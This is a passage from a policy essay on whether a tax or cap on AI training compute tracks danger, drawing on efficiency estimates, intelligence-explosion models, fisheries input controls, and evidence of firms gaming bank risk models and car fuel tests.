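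Even the lower estimates are a serious problem for a tax. If Epoch AI's range is right, officials would have to multiply the rate per FLOP by between 2 and 50 every year to keep the charge constant for a given capability.

The estimates also suggest how much of AI progress a compute tax could affect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves tenfold a year, the combined effect is equivalent to using 50 times more compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 40% of that growth. Its share is about 70% if efficiency only doubles each year and about 30% if efficiency improves 50-fold.

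This calculation treats the two trends as separate, but they may be linked. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may have come from two innovations that help more at larger scales. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. Epoch AI reports from the same research that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>.

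If that pattern continues at the scale of today's models, training compute is a better proxy than the yearly estimates suggest. A developer with little compute would not benefit fully from the new methods, and a tax that slowed the growth of compute would also slow the growth of efficiency. But the experiments used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated to 10<sup>23</sup>. Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress came from better training data, which may not depend on scale in the same way.

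Training compute could be least informative about danger when AI progress is fastest. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that do a growing share of AI research. In 49% of the simulations, progress kept accelerating even though computing hardware and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. That percentage is very uncertain, and the model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run training and experiments, which could slow progress. But if progress did accelerate this way, capabilities could rise rapidly without a matching rise in the compute being taxed.

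### Compute and test scores

At any given time, models with more training compute tend to score higher. Mertens and colleagues attributed the differences in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to several causes. Training compute accounted for 32% of the differences across all 809 models and 45% across 122 models from ten major developers. Much of the rest came from techniques particular to one developer or one model.

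Compute accounted for a much larger share of performance in the best models. Its share was 77% for the top model in the first year of the data and 88% for the top model at the end. Mertens and colleagues conclude that 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier come from compute.

This is good evidence that a company needs a lot of compute to lead the industry. It is weaker evidence that a compute tax would charge the leading companies correctly relative to one another. The record holder's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, enough to outweigh almost any difference in method. The runs taxed in a single year would be much closer in size. Even among models from the same developer, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. If two runs differ threefold in compute but could differ 41-fold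 in efficiency, compute is a poor guide to which is more capable.

Specialised skills vary even more. On a test of difficult mathematics, the same comparison gave a 186-fold difference. Dangerous skills such as hacking and virology are also specialised, so they may vary more than general test scores do. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general ECI with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On the index's software engineering version, it scored 164, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

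Harm also depends on more than the capability that tests measure. Suppose compute explained 45% of the variation in capability, capability explained 60% of the variation in harm (an invented figure), and compute was related to harm only through capability. If these relationships were linear, compute would explain 0.45 × 0.6, or 27%, of the variation in harm. Replacing the 60% with any other figure below 100% would still make compute a worse proxy for harm than for capability.

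Even if training compute predicted danger perfectly, danger might not rise in proportion to compute, as a charge per FLOP does. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises with the logarithm of compute. By their estimates, using ten times as much compute with the same methods gives a model about four times the time horizon. The factor ranges from just under three to about five and a half across Llama families. The total charge would be ten times as high for the larger run. If harm is proportional to the time horizon, a rate that is right for the smaller run is about two and a half times too high for the larger one. If harm grows much faster than the time horizon, the same rate is too low.

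### Capability from later training and longer answers

Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the best-scoring model they studied. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, was more capable but used less training compute, so OpenAI would have owed less for it under a compute tax. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' original scale, up from 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gain equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

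Epoch AI explains that OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training, and had applied it to a smaller model. Much of the recent improvement in post-training comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This has produced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. By one of Epoch AI's estimates, early reasoning models needed roughly a tenth of the compute that non-reasoning models needed to reach the same scores on some science and mathematics tests.

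Reinforcement learning still uses compute, so a tax on all training compute, including post-training, would cover it. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 may have been a temporary exception. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more or less capability than a FLOP of pre-training, and there is too little public data to tell which.

A bigger gap is that training compute leaves out the compute a model uses after training. A developer or user can have a model think for longer, try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or work with tools over many steps. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10<sup>24</sup> in a model that uses more compute on each answer. At $1 per 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, the tax would fall from $100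 million to $1 million. Ansari concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier.

That conclusion and Mertens and colleagues' figure of 80–90% can both be right. More training compute can make a model better at every amount of thinking, and the amount of thinking can also make a large difference to what any one model can do.

The cost of long answers offers some protection, because fewer people will try an attack that takes $1,000 of computing each time than one that takes $1. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about five- to tenfold a year for leading models. At that rate, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year and $10 to $40 in two. The model's training compute, and therefore its training tax, would stay the same.

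### Copied abilities and biological models

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a small model called DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. The total owed under a tax per FLOP would have been about 97% lower for the small model.

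Officials could also count the larger model's compute. But if 20 small models learned from one large model, officials would have to decide whether to charge for the large model's compute once, charge for it 20 times, or divide the charge among the small models. None of these is obviously right, because the harm from each small model depends on what it can do and who has it.

Distillation mainly spreads abilities that already exist, since somebody has to train the larger model first. A tax on the largest training runs could therefore slow the arrival of new dangers, but it would be much less useful against an existing danger that could be copied with little compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that, in the long run, regulation based on compute could become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

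Some narrow models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They may be poor at everything except biology, but some of the worst misuse could happen in biology. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on such data, a thousandth of the threshold for other models.

Under a single tax rate, a biological model at that threshold would owe $100,000 and a general model at the higher threshold would owe $100 million. If officials thought the two equally dangerous and wanted to tax them equally, they would need a rate for biological models a thousand times as high. They would then be judging danger by the kind of data as well as the amount of compute, and a developer that mixed biological and ordinary data would have reason to dispute which rate applied.

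### Why the defence of thresholds does not rescue a tax

Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made one of the best-known arguments against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises it for policymakers. Better data, later training and new designs can improve a model without more compute. Risk also depends on how people use the model and on its developer's safety measures. Cohere adds that a poorly chosen threshold could encourage developers to stay below it instead of making their models safer, and could divert attention from harms that smaller models already cause.

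Cohere's main evidence is a list of small models that beat much larger ones. For example, Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. But parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute, since a small model can train on more data. Aya 23 also came out about two years after BLOOM. Comparing models from different years shows that an old threshold goes out of date, but not that compute is a poor guide to which of this year's models deserve attention. Cohere also develops AI models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

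California's governor commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) after vetoing an AI safety bill. The report calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, because a law has to say whom it covers. It recommends that governments be able to change both a threshold's value and the quantity it measures. For instance, a state might begin with training compute and later replace it with test results or the number of users.

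Defenders of compute thresholds reply that officials can already do much of this, since they can raise or lower the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and review it regularly, and notes that the AI Act has no formula for updating it. Heim and Koessler also argue that the threshold only has to pick out models for closer examination.

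This defence of a threshold is reasonable, as the four invented runs show. If officials examine every run with compute of 3 or more, they examine C and D, which account for $6 million of the $8 million in expected harm. They then find that C is twice as dangerous as D and can require stronger safeguards for it. Compute is quite a good filter here, even though its R² is only 0.3. A threshold of 3.5 would have missed C, but officials could correct that by lowering it.

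Officials could not correct the tax in the same way. The 0.3 is already the result for the best possible line, so updating the rate cannot improve on it. A higher rate would bring C's tax closer to the harm but would overcharge D by even more. To charge C more than D, officials would have to measure something other than compute.

A mistaken update also does more damage under a tax. Suppose training becomes ten times as efficient in a year, but officials allow for only a doubling. With a threshold, they will miss some models they should have examined, but they will still fully examine those well above the line. With a tax meant to keep up with efficiency, every developer will pay a fifth of the intended rate.

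### The data that would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from a confidential register of large training runs. For each run, it would record the compute used in pre-training and post-training, any larger model whose answers went into the training data, and how much compute the finished model typically uses per task. Developers have these figures, but much of the public evidence leaves them out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, for example, excludes proprietary models that lack good estimates of training compute. A register would also help researchers measure efficiency better, and Tadepalli considers such measurement the most valuable step toward knowing whether AI progress could accelerate by itself.

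Researchers could also test directly whether new methods help more at larger scales, by training models with old and new methods using well above 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. If the new methods' advantage kept growing with scale, compute would be a more durable tax base than the yearly estimates imply.

Harm is harder to measure than training compute. Bommasani and colleagues recommend requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. If the reports named the model involved, officials could compare its training compute with harms such as fraud and cyberattacks. But people might report too few incidents, as seems to happen with reactions to vaccines, and the reports would provide little information about catastrophes that had not occurred. Officials would have to assess those risks using tests of dangerous abilities and experts' estimates. Random errors in the estimates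 would make R² look lower than it really is but would not bias the slope of the regression line. If the experts assumed that larger models were more dangerous, however, their estimates would make compute look like a better proxy for danger than it is.

Large training runs may also be too few to give a clear answer quickly. With ten runs, a measured R² of 0.3 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from 0 to about 0.77. With 40 runs, the range would still be about 0.08 to 0.54. Including smaller models would add data, but a close relationship across models of all sizes could hide a weak one among the large runs that a tax would cover.

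Officials would also need to know which developers cut back when compute becomes more expensive. They might learn this from how developers have responded to changes in chip prices, or from a low initial tax. If R² among the taxed runs were around 0.8 and careful and careless developers responded similarly, a tax on compute would achieve most of the benefit of an ideal tax. If R² were around 0.1, a flat fee for each large run would work almost as well, and officials would need to count operations only to decide which runs owed the fee.

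## What limits on fishing effort show about limiting one input

A charge or cap on training compute would change how developers build models, because a developer that got more capability from each operation would pay less or stay under the cap. Economists call it input substitution when firms use more of an unregulated input because another is taxed or capped. Some of the best evidence on it comes from fisheries, where governments have spent decades limiting boats, nets and days at sea.

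### Why regulators counted boats

Overfishing is an externality, since a crew that lands a tonne of salmon keeps the money but leaves fewer fish for everyone else. The obvious remedy is to limit the catch, but then officials have to weigh the fish at every port and stop crews from selling some in secret or throwing the less valuable ones back dead. Counting the boats in a harbour is much easier, and officials can do it before anyone has caught a fish. People favour taxing or capping training compute for much the same reasons.

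The weakness of a limit on boats follows from a standard equation, which Hoyle (2024) sets out in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*:

catch = catchability × effort × stock

Fishing effort is measured in boats, days or hooks. Catchability is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Suppose a bay holds 10,000 tonnes of fish and each boat removes 0.01% of them, or 1 tonne, a day. A fleet that fishes for 1,000 boat-days catches about 1,000 tonnes. If officials allow only 800 boat-days, the catch falls to about 800 tonnes. But if the owners then buy nets that remove 0.0125% a day, the fleet can obey the limit and still catch about 1,000 tonnes.

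Catchability can rise in two ways. Owners may respond to a limit by adding crew, gear or engine power that it does not cover. Equipment and skill also improve over the years, with or without a limit. Fisheries scientists call this gradual improvement technology creep.

### Salmon, prawns and halibut

British Columbia's salmon fishery was open to anyone until 1968. From 1969 the Canadian government licensed only boats with an established record, about 5,800 of them. Each boat's fishing effort kept growing, so in 1971 the government also limited tonnage, a measure of a boat's size. It kept adding rules for the rest of the decade as fishers found ways around them.

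In *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery* (1991), Dupont found that owners could replace tonnage with other inputs on two of the four types of boat. Dupont's earlier conference paper, *Input Controls in a Fishery* (1990), gives some of the numbers, based on a survey of the 1982 season. On seiners, the largest boats, a 10% tighter tonnage limit would have led owners to use about 4% more gear. The limit worked better on boats that used both gillnets and trolling lines, where owners with 10% less tonnage would also have used about 5% less labour and 6% less fuel.

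The limit was weak for seiners, which mattered because they landed 38% of the fish despite making up only 8% of the fleet. But the evidence is thin, since the sample included just 21 seiners and the result for their gear was only weakly significant.

Substitution was not the fishery's most expensive problem either. Dupont (1989), in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, estimated what was left of the fishery's revenue after paying for boats, crews, fuel and gear at normal rates. The result for 1982 was a loss of C$38.7 million. Removing the surplus boats, 22% of the fleet, would have turned that into a gain of C$14.1 million. Letting the remaining boats be the best size would have raised the gain to C$35.5 million, and a fleet made up entirely of seiners would have raised it to C$69.4 million. Substitution therefore accounted for about C$21 million, less than the surplus boats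 or the mix of boat types. But these figures measure wasted money and assume the same total catch, so they don't show how much a limit on boats reduces fishing, which is the more important question for AI.

In Australia's northern prawn fishery, the regulator limited the size of boats and engines from 1985 to 2001. Owners turned to longer headropes, the ropes along the top of a trawl net's mouth, so that their boats could sweep a wider strip of sea. *Technical efficiency effects of input controls* (Kompas, Che and Grafton, 2004) uses records from individual boats between 1990 and 2000 to estimate technical efficiency, which is how close a boat comes to the largest catch possible with its inputs. Efficiency was higher on boats with bigger hulls and engines and lower on boats with longer headropes. Efficiency declined as the limits on hulls and engines became stricter.

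Kompas and colleagues count this as a failure because the regulator wanted an efficient fleet. A government trying to slow AI development might be satisfied with the same result, since a limit on compute would still slow developers who replaced it with something less effective.

Alaska limited how long boats could fish for halibut. Officials set a total catch each year and closed the season when they expected that the boats had caught that amount. More boats joined and crews set their hooks faster, so by the early 1990s the season in the main areas had shrunk from months to two or three days a year. Crews fished through storms and abandoned gear they had no time to haul in. In 1995 the government gave each owner a share of the total catch, and the season went back to about eight months.

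The short seasons were wasteful and dangerous, but they kept the catch fairly close to the target. Officials weighed the catch, so they could shorten the season whenever boats began catching fish faster.

The northern prawn fishery later did fairly well without catch quotas for each boat. Around 2000 the regulator began limiting headrope length. A government buyout cut the fleet to 52 boats by 2007, and officials adjusted the seasons to protect the overfished tiger prawns, which then recovered. The fishery lost A$13.9 million in 2004–05 and made A$8.1 million in 2007–08, although much of the improvement came from larger catches of banana prawns. It probably helped that the regulator limited the substitute as well as the original inputs, and had few boats to monitor.

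### How easily one input replaces another

Economists measure how easily people can replace one input with another by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If compute becomes 10% more expensive relative to researchers and developers respond by using about 5% less compute per researcher, the elasticity is about 0.5.

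Suppose the output of a research project is √(compute × labour). This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a formula economists often use for production, here with equal weight on both inputs. Its elasticity of substitution is 1. With 100 units of each input, output is 100. If a cap halves compute to 50, the developer can get back to 100 by doubling labour to 200, because √(50 × 200) = 100.

Now suppose every experiment needs exactly one unit of compute and one of labour, so the elasticity is 0. If compute falls to 50, output also falls to 50, and hiring more researchers does not raise it.

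A more general formula covers these cases and everything in between. If the two inputs count equally, output is

(½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>, with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

where *K* is compute, *L* is labour and *σ* is the elasticity. (At 0 and 1 the formula breaks down, and the two simpler functions take its place.) Starting from equal amounts of both inputs, it gives these results:

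| Elasticity | Labour needed if compute is halved | Labour needed if compute falls to a tenth | Output with 100 times the labour and the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | No change |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 2.1 times | 24 times | 7 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 35 times |

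If the elasticity is below 1, extra labour can raise output only up to a limit. At 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double output. Above 1 there is no limit, and a cap on compute mostly changes how developers do their research.

### Compute and research labour

Training a model has its own version of the catch equation:

effective compute = efficiency × training compute

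Two models with the same effective compute should be about equally capable, so doubling efficiency makes up for halving compute. It is less clear what developers need to raise efficiency. They use researchers, better data, compute for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do research.

American export controls have already led one AI company to replace a restricted hardware feature with skilled labour, much as prawn fishers replaced engines with nets. In 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computed about as fast as its best chip but had slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on H800s, and its engineers wrote special code to get around the slow connections. By the time the model came out, the United States had banned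 sales of the H800 too.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first statistical estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in AI research. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies responded by using far more research compute per employee, that would suggest compute can easily substitute for labour.

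The first version of the model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means 62% more labour would make up for losing half the compute. That elasticity cannot hold for very large cuts. With the equal weights in the table, it implies that about three times as much labour could replace compute entirely, but nobody could develop today's AI models without running experiments.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. It calculates how many of these a company can run by dividing its research compute by the compute used to train its largest model. A company with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for research can run ten full-scale experiments if its largest model takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, but only one if it takes 10<sup>26</sup>. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate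 is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. The first relies on somewhat better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. In most of their checks, the first estimate stayed above 1 and the second stayed near zero or below. One check, which calculated compute prices differently, reduced the first estimate to 0.89. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that matters most.

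The data are also weak. The companies did not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This implies that the number of full-scale experiments never changed, an assumption they warn could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Newer work hasn't settled the question. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence on compute as mixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that even if AI did much of the research, progress could be held up by a shortage of data, of human labour for the parts AI cannot do, or of compute for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. A shortage of labour or data would make a limit on compute harder to get around, but a shortage of compute would partly be a result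 of the limit itself.

The answer matters only if the limit covers the compute that researchers use. A cap on the size of each training run would leave a developer free to buy more chips for experiments, just as a limit on boats' tonnage leaves their owners free to add gear. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, such a cap could even speed up research. If the cap holds the largest run at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP while research compute grows from 10<sup>26</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, the developer can run five full-scale experiments instead of one, and efficiency would probably improve faster.

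### When software supplies the labour

Better methods can increase the amount of AI research labour, whereas a better net does not add fishing crews. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its inference compute and on how efficiently it uses that compute. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough inference compute to run AI systems that do the work of another 2,000. If better methods halve the compute each system needs, the same chips can run enough systems to do the work of 4,000, and the company's research labour rises from the equivalent of 3,000 researchers to 5,000. Those extra researchers may find further improvements, which would increase research labour again.

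Whitfill and Wu worked out when this loop would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. One condition concerns the "fishing out" of ideas, economists' term for discoveries getting harder once the easy ones have been made. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes this with a number, *r*. In the long run, if research effort grows by 10% a year, efficiency grows by about 10% × *r*. If *r* is above 1, a fully automated research workforce would grow fast enough to overcome the increasing difficulty. The paper cites central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

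The other condition is the elasticity. If it is above 1, an *r* above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. If it is below 1, research output soon reaches the ceiling set by compute. Progress can then accelerate only if ideas become easier to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. In that case, limiting all of a developer's compute would greatly slow its research, even if it had millions of AI researchers.

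Tadepalli likewise treats research tasks as complements, so a task only humans can do slows the whole project, but in that model the share of such tasks shrinks as AI improves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* says the gains from AI's help with research have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. Whitfill and Wu's data predate this change, since they assume AI did no research before 2025. An estimate based on how companies traded off chips against human staff may not apply to AI systems that are cheap to copy but need chips themselves.

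### How quickly a fixed limit loosens

Technology creep, the second way around a limit, happens even when no one is trying to avoid the limit. Hoyle reports that in the northern prawn fishery, boats with satellite navigation alone caught 4% more than boats with neither satellite navigation nor a plotter, a device that records positions on a chart. Boats with both caught 7% more in the first year, 9% in the second and 12% in the third, as skippers learned to use the plotter.

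Estimates of the overall rate vary. The University of British Columbia's summary of research by Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, published in 2019, puts it at 2% a year. *Technological development in fisheries management* puts the average at 3.2%. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* gives an average of 3.5%, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones.

The length of a study explains some of the variation. Palomares and Pauly found that longer studies give lower estimates, roughly following the formula 13.8 × years<sup>−0.511</sup>, which gives 4.3% a year for a ten-year study and 1.3% for a hundred-year one. They suggest that short studies often follow the introduction of an especially useful device, which would make their estimates too high. Hoyle adds that long studies tend to underestimate the increase because they miss new equipment on old boats and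 the gradual growth of knowledge. Most of the 51 estimates that Palomares and Pauly reviewed are between 2% and 4%.

AI training has become more efficient much faster than fishing has. Even the older estimate of a threefold improvement each year is far above the range for fishing, and tenfold a year is a reasonable guess for recent years.

| Yearly improvement | Time until a fixed limit allows twice as much | Limit needed after five years for the same effect |
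|---|---|---|
| Fishing, 2% | 35 years | 91% of the original |
| Fishing, 4% | 18 years | 82% |
| AI training, threefold | 7.6 months | 0.4% |
| AI training, tenfold | 3.6 months | 0.001% |

A limit on fishing effort would keep most of its effect if the regulator left it unchanged for five years. If AI training became three times as efficient each year, a cap on training compute of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in five years to keep the same effect. The lower cap would then apply to universities and startups, not only to the few rich companies it was meant for.

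*Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections* (Scherrer and Galbraith, 2020) uses a computer model of the world's fisheries to study limits that keep up with technology. In the model, the regulator sets the permitted effort by dividing the share of fish it wants caught by the current catchability, which is the share caught per unit of effort. Permitted effort therefore shrinks every year as technology raises catchability. If regulation is weak, better technology sustains catches and profits for a while even as the number of fish falls, so the fishery looks healthier than it is.

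Kleiven, Espeland and colleagues (2022), in *Technological creep masks continued decline in a lobster (Homarus gammarus) fishery*, fished for lobsters in Norway with old and modern traps to measure how much the traps had improved. Catch records suggested that lobsters had declined by 70% between 1928 and 2019, but correcting for better technology raised the figure to 92%. The corrected figure leaves 8% of the lobsters instead of 30%, so fishing had become nearly four times as effective at a given abundance, an improvement of only about 1.5% a year. A government that tracked only the compute in the largest training runs could make the same mistake much sooner, by taking steady compute to mean steady capability.

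A cap on training compute can delay AI progress even if efficiency gains quickly loosen it. Suppose training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows fifteenfold. Developers would then reach 100 times today's effective compute in about 1.7 years. If the government froze the compute in the largest runs and efficiency kept growing threefold, they would take about 4.2 years. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, the freeze would lengthen the wait only from about 1.2 years to 2. These delays would be shorter if the freeze led developers to work more on efficiency, and longer if it also covered experiments and slowed research.

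The Dutch herring fishery shows how far a government might have to go to stop the loosening. Hoyle cites a study of the sixteenth to nineteenth centuries which found that the law prevented technical change, with almost no innovation for more than 300 years. The draft treaty's prohibition on some AI research has a similar purpose, but it would be much harder to enforce, because a better training method may be a few lines of code that a researcher tested on a small model, while a new kind of net is visible to anyone who inspects the boat.

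### Weighing the catch

Fisheries can limit the catch itself instead of fishing effort. When Alaska gave halibut boat owners shares of the catch, better technology no longer undermined the limit. A boat with better gear simply reached its quota sooner, and officials could check compliance by weighing the fish. AI regulators have no equivalent, because the harm from an AI catastrophe can't be measured until it has happened. A capability score is the nearest substitute, but it measures something closer to a boat's fishing capacity than to its catch.

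Mistakes in fisheries also tend to become apparent gradually. If boats catch too much, fish usually become scarcer and catches fall, which gives officials some time to react, although better technology can hide the decline. If a compute cap were too loose, officials might get no such warning before a dangerous model appeared.

AI may be easier to regulate than fishing in one respect, because very few companies make advanced AI chips, whereas shipyards all over the world can build fishing boats. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that controlled the supply could make it very hard for a developer to acquire chips in secret.

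But developers that can't easily get more chips may still be able to make up for them with other inputs. Control over the supply prevents a developer from exceeding its limit, but how much it can achieve within that limit depends on the elasticity of substitution. DeepSeek could not easily build a replacement for Nvidia's best chips, but it could write better software for the ones it had.

The northern prawn regulator dealt with substitution by limiting the headrope too. A government could similarly limit compute for experiments and for AI systems that do research, as well as for training runs, though it could not limit the ideas of human researchers. The inference compute that runs those AI systems also serves hospitals, schools and other customers, so officials would have to tell the two uses apart. The AI Futures Project's rule that companies must use perhaps 70% of their compute to serve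 customers is one way to do this, because it limits research and training together to the remaining 30%. That share would still produce more progress each year as methods improved, and its absolute size would grow with every new data centre unless the government also limited total compute.

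## Whether capability tests and risk estimates hold up when money depends on them

A tax on test scores or estimated risk would not depend on which inputs a developer used, so replacing compute with researchers would not lower it. But the developer would gain from gaming the measurement. A measure that is accurate when used only for information can become much less accurate once payments depend on it.

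### Paying for one task out of two

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. In their model, a worker has two tasks, and the employer can measure only one. A teacher, for example, should raise test scores and teach pupils to think for themselves. A bonus for test scores makes drilling more rewarding, so the teacher may spend less time on everything else.

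A tax that rewards only test results can make AI less safe. Suppose a developer has ten safety engineers. Some train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which officials can test, and the rest look for dangers that no test covers. Each kind of work is useless without the other, so let safety be the number of engineers on one multiplied by the number on the other. With no tax, the developer splits them evenly to protect its reputation, and safety is 5 × 5, or 25. If the tax leads it to move three engineers to the tested work, safety falls to 8 × 2, or 16. If it moves all five, safety falls to zero. Holmström and Milgrom showed that in a case this extreme, the best reward for the measured task is zero, even if the measurement is perfect.

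That result depends on the two tasks competing for the same people, and on the developer doing some of both without a reward. If the tax instead led the developer to hire five more engineers for the tested work, safety would double to 50.

Gaming the assessment can be treated as another task that officials reward by accident. Suppose real safety work that prevents *r* million dollars of harm a year costs *r*²/20 million dollars. The developer can also take *g* million dollars off its assessed harm without making anyone safer, at a cost of *g*²/20 million dollars. If the tax is $1 per dollar of assessed harm, the developer does both until the next dollar off the assessment costs a dollar, so *r* and *g* are both 10. Assessed harm falls by $20 million and real harm by $10 million, but the developer has spent $10 million, so society gains nothing. If the tax is 50 cents, *r* and *g* are both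 5, and the developer spends $2.5 million in total and prevents $5 million of harm.

With costs of this shape, the best tax rate is the marginal damage multiplied by the share of the measured improvement that is real. If less than half of the improvement is real, a tax at the full marginal damage is worse than no tax.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

Bank regulators have already tried making companies pay according to their own risk estimates. Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. The requirement used to be the same for every loan in a broad category. From 2007, under international rules called Basel II, large banks could use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default within a year. A lower estimate meant that the bank needed less capital. (The FDIC's premiums, by contrast,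 use a model that the regulator controls.)

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied German banks, whose supervisors approved their risk models one group of loans at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm and both estimate its chance of default, with only one bank's capital requirement depending on the estimate. For the same firm in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than those that did not. Losses on those loans were no lower. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

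The banks seem to have known these loans were risky, because they charged interest rates at least as high as on other loans. They also understated risk more when they had more to gain from it, for example when they were short of capital.

An inspector looking for altered numbers might still have found none. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate did not change significantly. The errors were worse for loans made after the reform, and Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the models themselves less accurate. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, which gave them many defensible choices. The understatement was larger where the rules let banks estimate more of the numbers themselves. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules, such as a minimum ratio of capital to total assets.

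A developer's estimate of the harm from its model would leave at least as much room for choice, as SaferAI's long lists of assumptions about attackers show. It would also be harder to check, because catastrophes are too rare to expose a bias within a few years, as German borrowers' defaults did.

### Cars that did better in the laboratory

Fuel tests seem harder to game than a bank's own model, because an outside laboratory runs every car through the same series of speeds. European carmakers had used one such test for labels and advertising for about a decade when, in 2007, the European Union announced carbon limits based on its results. Many countries began tying their car taxes to those results that year too.

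Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the official ratings with fuel-card records from 266,000 Dutch drivers, mostly in company cars. Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the laboratory, and cars released in 2014 used almost 55% more. About 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began did not occur on the road. The gap between road and laboratory fuel use grew for all ten of the carmakers with the most data, and it still grew after adjustments for car type, age and distance driven.

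The carmakers funded the laboratories, and the rules let testers prepare a car in ways no owner would. If the gaming formula above applied and 35% of the improvement were real, the best tax on rated emissions would be 35% of the damage from real emissions.

Fuel economy sells cars, so carmakers already had a reason to want good ratings before 2007, yet the gap stayed fairly small. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, regulation roughly tripled a carmaker's gain from gaming the test when its competitors stayed honest. This is fairly direct evidence that a test can be accurate enough to help shoppers compare cars but too easily gamed for a regulator to rely on.

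The gap rose by similar amounts for most car models, so its spread hardly changed. The test may therefore still have ranked them reasonably well, even though it made nearly all of them look too clean. If AI tests failed in the same way, a threshold that needed only a ranking might still work, but a tax on the score would collect too little from everybody.

Car buyers also had little reason to object. Gaming let carmakers meet the limits cheaply, and in the simulations buyers gained more from lower prices than they lost from having less accurate information. Companies that buy AI services might likewise be happy for developers to avoid a tax that would raise their bills.

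### Auditors who no longer answered to the factory

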